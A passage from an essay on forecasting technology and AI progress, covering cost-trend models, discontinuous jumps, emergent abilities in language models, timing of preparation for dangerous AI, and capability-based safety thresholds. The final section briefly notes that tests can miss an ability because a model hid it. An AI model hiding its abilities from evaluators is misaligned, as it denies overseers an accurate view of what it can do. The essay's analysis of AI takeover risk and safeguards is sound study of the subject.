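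### Fifty-three technologies

A fairer test than anecdotes is to apply one forecasting method to many technologies and count the errors. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for costs. They started with 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. They modelled each as a random walk with drift:

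yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

where y is the logarithm of the cost in a given year, μ is the average yearly change and n is a random shock. Each year starts from wherever the previous one ended, so the shocks accumulate. A factory fire that raises the price this year raises the forecast for every later year too, instead of fading as the price returns to a fixed line.

If K is the typical size of a shock, and a forecaster has estimated the trend from m yearly changes, the expected squared error after τ years is

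K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which nobody can avoid. The τ²/m comes from getting the trend slightly wrong, which matters more the further ahead one forecasts. The table shows the typical error when K is 0.15, Farmer and Lafond's figure for solar panels. An error of 2 times means the real cost is about double or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 33 yearly changes |
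|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 | 1.6 times | 1.4 times |
| 10 | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 20 | 4.5 times | 2.3 times |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making 6,391 forecasts from many points in the past, each using only six years of data and looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about double the predicted size because good and bad years tend to come in runs.

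With that correction, they could assign probabilities to a forecast. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending the trend to 2030 gives about $0.15, with roughly a two-thirds chance of a price between $0.05 and $0.42. They estimated about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can predict technology, but it covers only technologies whose costs fell. Farmer and Lafond selected them using information that a forecaster at the start would not have had. The first commercial nuclear power station and the first practical solar panels appeared within two years of each other in the 1950s. Solar panels have since become more than 2,000 times cheaper, while nuclear electricity in America has become two or three times more expensive. Nuclear power was one of the 13 technologies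 Farmer and Lafond dropped. They also found that the technologies that improved fastest had the largest shocks, which may make AI harder to forecast.

Humanoid robots have only a few years of price data, so forecasts of their cost belong in the middle column of the table at best. Learning curves, which tie cost to the number of robots ever made, would not provide much of an independent check. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared them with forecasts that extend price trends over time and found that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Both methods forecast only cost, so a price forecast for a robot arm in 2035 would not show whether the arm could load a dishwasher.

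### How often progress jumps

A smooth trend is less useful for prediction if sudden jumps often interrupt it. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measured jumps by how many years ahead of the previous trend an advance came. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

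AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Some of these were doubtful because the earlier trend was unclear. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century. The atomic bomb was the largest step in the history of explosives, worth about 7,000 years of progress in energy per kilogram. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was worth about 2,000 years of progress in message speed.

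About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied contained at least one clear jump equal to a century of progress at the earlier rate. That share overstates how common such jumps are in technology generally, because AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain one. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Katja Grace describes much of the data as at least somewhat unreliable, though she expects the broad outlines to be correct. *A prior for technological discontinuities* is a separate, quicker survey of 50 technologies, about 12 of which seemed to have had a big jump. AI Impacts had measured eight of the 50 and found jumps in only three, although nearly all eight seemed to have had big jumps in the quicker survey. Large jumps are therefore uncommon but not extremely rare.

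AI Impacts found no jump worth ten years of progress in either of its AI trends, which were the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image recognition contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. This offers limited reassurance, because smaller jumps can also be large in a fast-moving field. If an ability doubles every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a billionfold increase. A jump worth one year would be an eightfold increase, and AI Impacts did not count jumps that small.

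Whether progress jumped also depended on how it was measured. The atomic bomb was an enormous jump in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. Jumps appeared in 13 of 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the length of a bridge, but in only two of six that tracked how well a product did its main job.

### Do AI abilities appear suddenly?

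Researchers have had a similar argument about language models. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks, including some arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. They called an ability *emergent* if it was absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results.

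A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the suddenness came from the scoring. Suppose a model must write a 20-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. As its accuracy on each digit rises from 70% to 90% to 99%, its score rises from about 0.1% to 12% to 82%. The score stays near zero and then shoots up, even though the model improves steadily. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under just two harsh scoring rules. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, or asked enough questions to detect very low success rates, the improvement in arithmetic looked smooth.

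This explains many of the sudden rises, but a bank that needs a correct account number has no use for 19 correct digits. Similarly, someone worried about an AI breaking into a power station cares whether the whole attack works. A smooth measure helps these people only if they are already tracking it and know the level at which the AI starts to succeed at the whole task.

Later work has narrowed the dispute without ending it. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had used models with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to accurately predict GPT-4's average error at predicting text, but that some abilities remained hard to predict. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that models did no better than chance on some tasks until their average error fell below a certain level, even under smoother scoring rules. Charlie Snell and colleagues found the same year that researchers could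 predict when larger models would learn a task by giving small ones extra training on it, though only for models with up to about four times the computing power. These studies mostly concern what models learn from more text and computing power. Companies now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning and on tools, so a forecast based on size alone leaves out much of the recent progress.

AI's average performance over many tasks seems fairly predictable, but its particular abilities often are not. METR's time horizon has risen steadily enough that people debate its doubling time, yet researchers in 2024 expected AI to take about 30 years to solve a problem that it solved in two. Similarly, in XDOF's robot tests, failures to spread out a T-shirt were good evidence about the models that failed but not about GPT-6.2 Astra, which succeeded.

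### What follows from not knowing

Even if nobody can predict technology, it doesn't follow that there is no need to worry yet, though people sometimes argue that it does. If the date is unknown, a confident claim that dangerous machines are a century away is as unjustified as one that they are two years away.

Suppose that preparation will take ten years and that the median forecast for the arrival of dangerous AI is 20 years away. This appears to leave ten years to spare. How safe that is depends on the spread of the forecast. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so AI is as likely to arrive in less than half the median time as in more than double. The parameter σ sets the width of the curve. If preparation starts now, the chance of being caught unprepared is the chance that AI arrives within ten years, which is

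Φ(ln(10/20)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. The table also shows what happens if people wait five years before starting, or start now and finish in five years instead of ten.

| σ | Middle two-thirds of arrival times | Start now | Start in five years | Start now, work twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18–22 years | 0% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 12–33 years | 8% | 28% | 0.3% |
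| 1 | 7–54 years | 24% | 39% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 4–90 years | 32% | 42% | 18% |

Someone nearly certain of the date can wait five years with almost no risk. At σ = 0.5, the same wait raises the chance of being unprepared by 20 percentage points. Wider uncertainty can therefore strengthen the case for starting early, even when the median date stays the same.

It doesn't do so without limit. At σ = 1 the five-year wait adds about 14 points, and at 1.5 only about 10, because more of the dangerous cases then come too early for a ten-year programme to help whenever it starts. Working faster becomes more valuable instead. Finishing in half the time removes 8 points of risk at σ = 0.5 and 16 at σ = 1. Very uncertain people should therefore put more weight on measures that they could complete quickly. (The example treats the ten years as known, whereas the earlier preparation model allowed for uncertainty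 about how long the work takes.)

Disagreement among informed people is one reason to use a wide spread. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not to arrive within ten years, and Lee disagrees. Someone who cannot tell which of them is right, and gives their views equal weight, should put the chance at a quarter or more.

### Objections

This reasoning does not justify preparing for every threat whose timing is unknown, such as an alien invasion. A forecast with a median of 20 years, even with a wide spread, requires some positive reason to put the median there. For AI, the reason is that companies are spending enormous sums on building it and its measured abilities are rising. The size of the probability matters too. If a $10 billion programme lowers the chance of a $100 trillion loss by one in a thousand, it saves $100 billion on average and is worth paying for. If it lowers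 the chance by only one in a million, it saves $100 million on average, which is less than it costs.

Physicists had a similar argument about the chain reaction. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* (If Anyone Builds It), Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi about the idea, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" He explained that he meant it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi's estimate may have been reasonable, since things with a 10% chance do happen, but calling the idea "nuts" made the estimate sound like a reason to do nothing.

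A better objection is that early work may aim at the wrong technology. Szilard's patent is an example, as he spent time on reactions that could never have worked. Popper argued more generally that people cannot plan adequately for discoveries they have not made, so he recommended small reforms, one at a time, that they could correct when something went wrong.

Szilard's work was still useful despite his mistakes. When he learned of fission, he already understood what a chain reaction would mean, and in August 1939 he drafted much of the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. Early work on AI could be useful in the same way if it deals with problems that many designs share, such as how to check what a system is trying to do. Popper's advice is harder to apply to an AI takeover, because small corrections work only if people can still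 make them. But it is a good reason to try out safeguards on today's weaker systems, where mistakes still do little harm.

Repeated warnings also lose credibility. If the chance of a disaster is 10% a year, someone who says so every year has a 59% chance of seeing five years pass without one. If that happens, many listeners will conclude that the warning was wrong, even though the estimate was correct. People keep leaving buildings when fire alarms ring, though there is hardly ever a fire, because leaving takes only a few minutes. Pausing AI development for a year is a far greater sacrifice, so people would lose patience with false alarms much sooner.

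### Abilities instead of dates

Tying precautions to what AI systems can do, instead of to a date, avoids some of these difficulties. A government or company decides in advance that if a model passes a certain test, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, nobody may release it without particular safeguards. People who expect that ability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2060 can agree on the same rule, and if the sceptics are right, it burdens them little. The rule has the same form as Popper's conditional predictions. It could also provide something closer to Yudkowsky's missing fire alarm, because people would have agreed on what the test meant before anyone took it.

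The threshold has to leave time to act. Suppose the danger starts when AI can do 40-hour jobs, the length of job it can do doubles every four months, and the safeguards take a year to build. A year is three doublings, so work on the safeguards has to start when AI can do five-hour jobs. If the doubling time turns out to be two months, AI will reach 40-hour jobs in six months, when the safeguards are half built. A sudden jump worth a year of progress would leave no time to build them.

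Tests can also miss an ability because the testers didn't know how to bring it out or because the model hid it. It is also difficult to choose tests for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of. Companies can reduce these problems by setting thresholds well below the level they fear and by testing often, including during training. Such a policy does not need a forecast of when a dangerous ability will appear, but it still needs an estimate of how fast AI is improving, and people have to revise the thresholds when that estimate changes.
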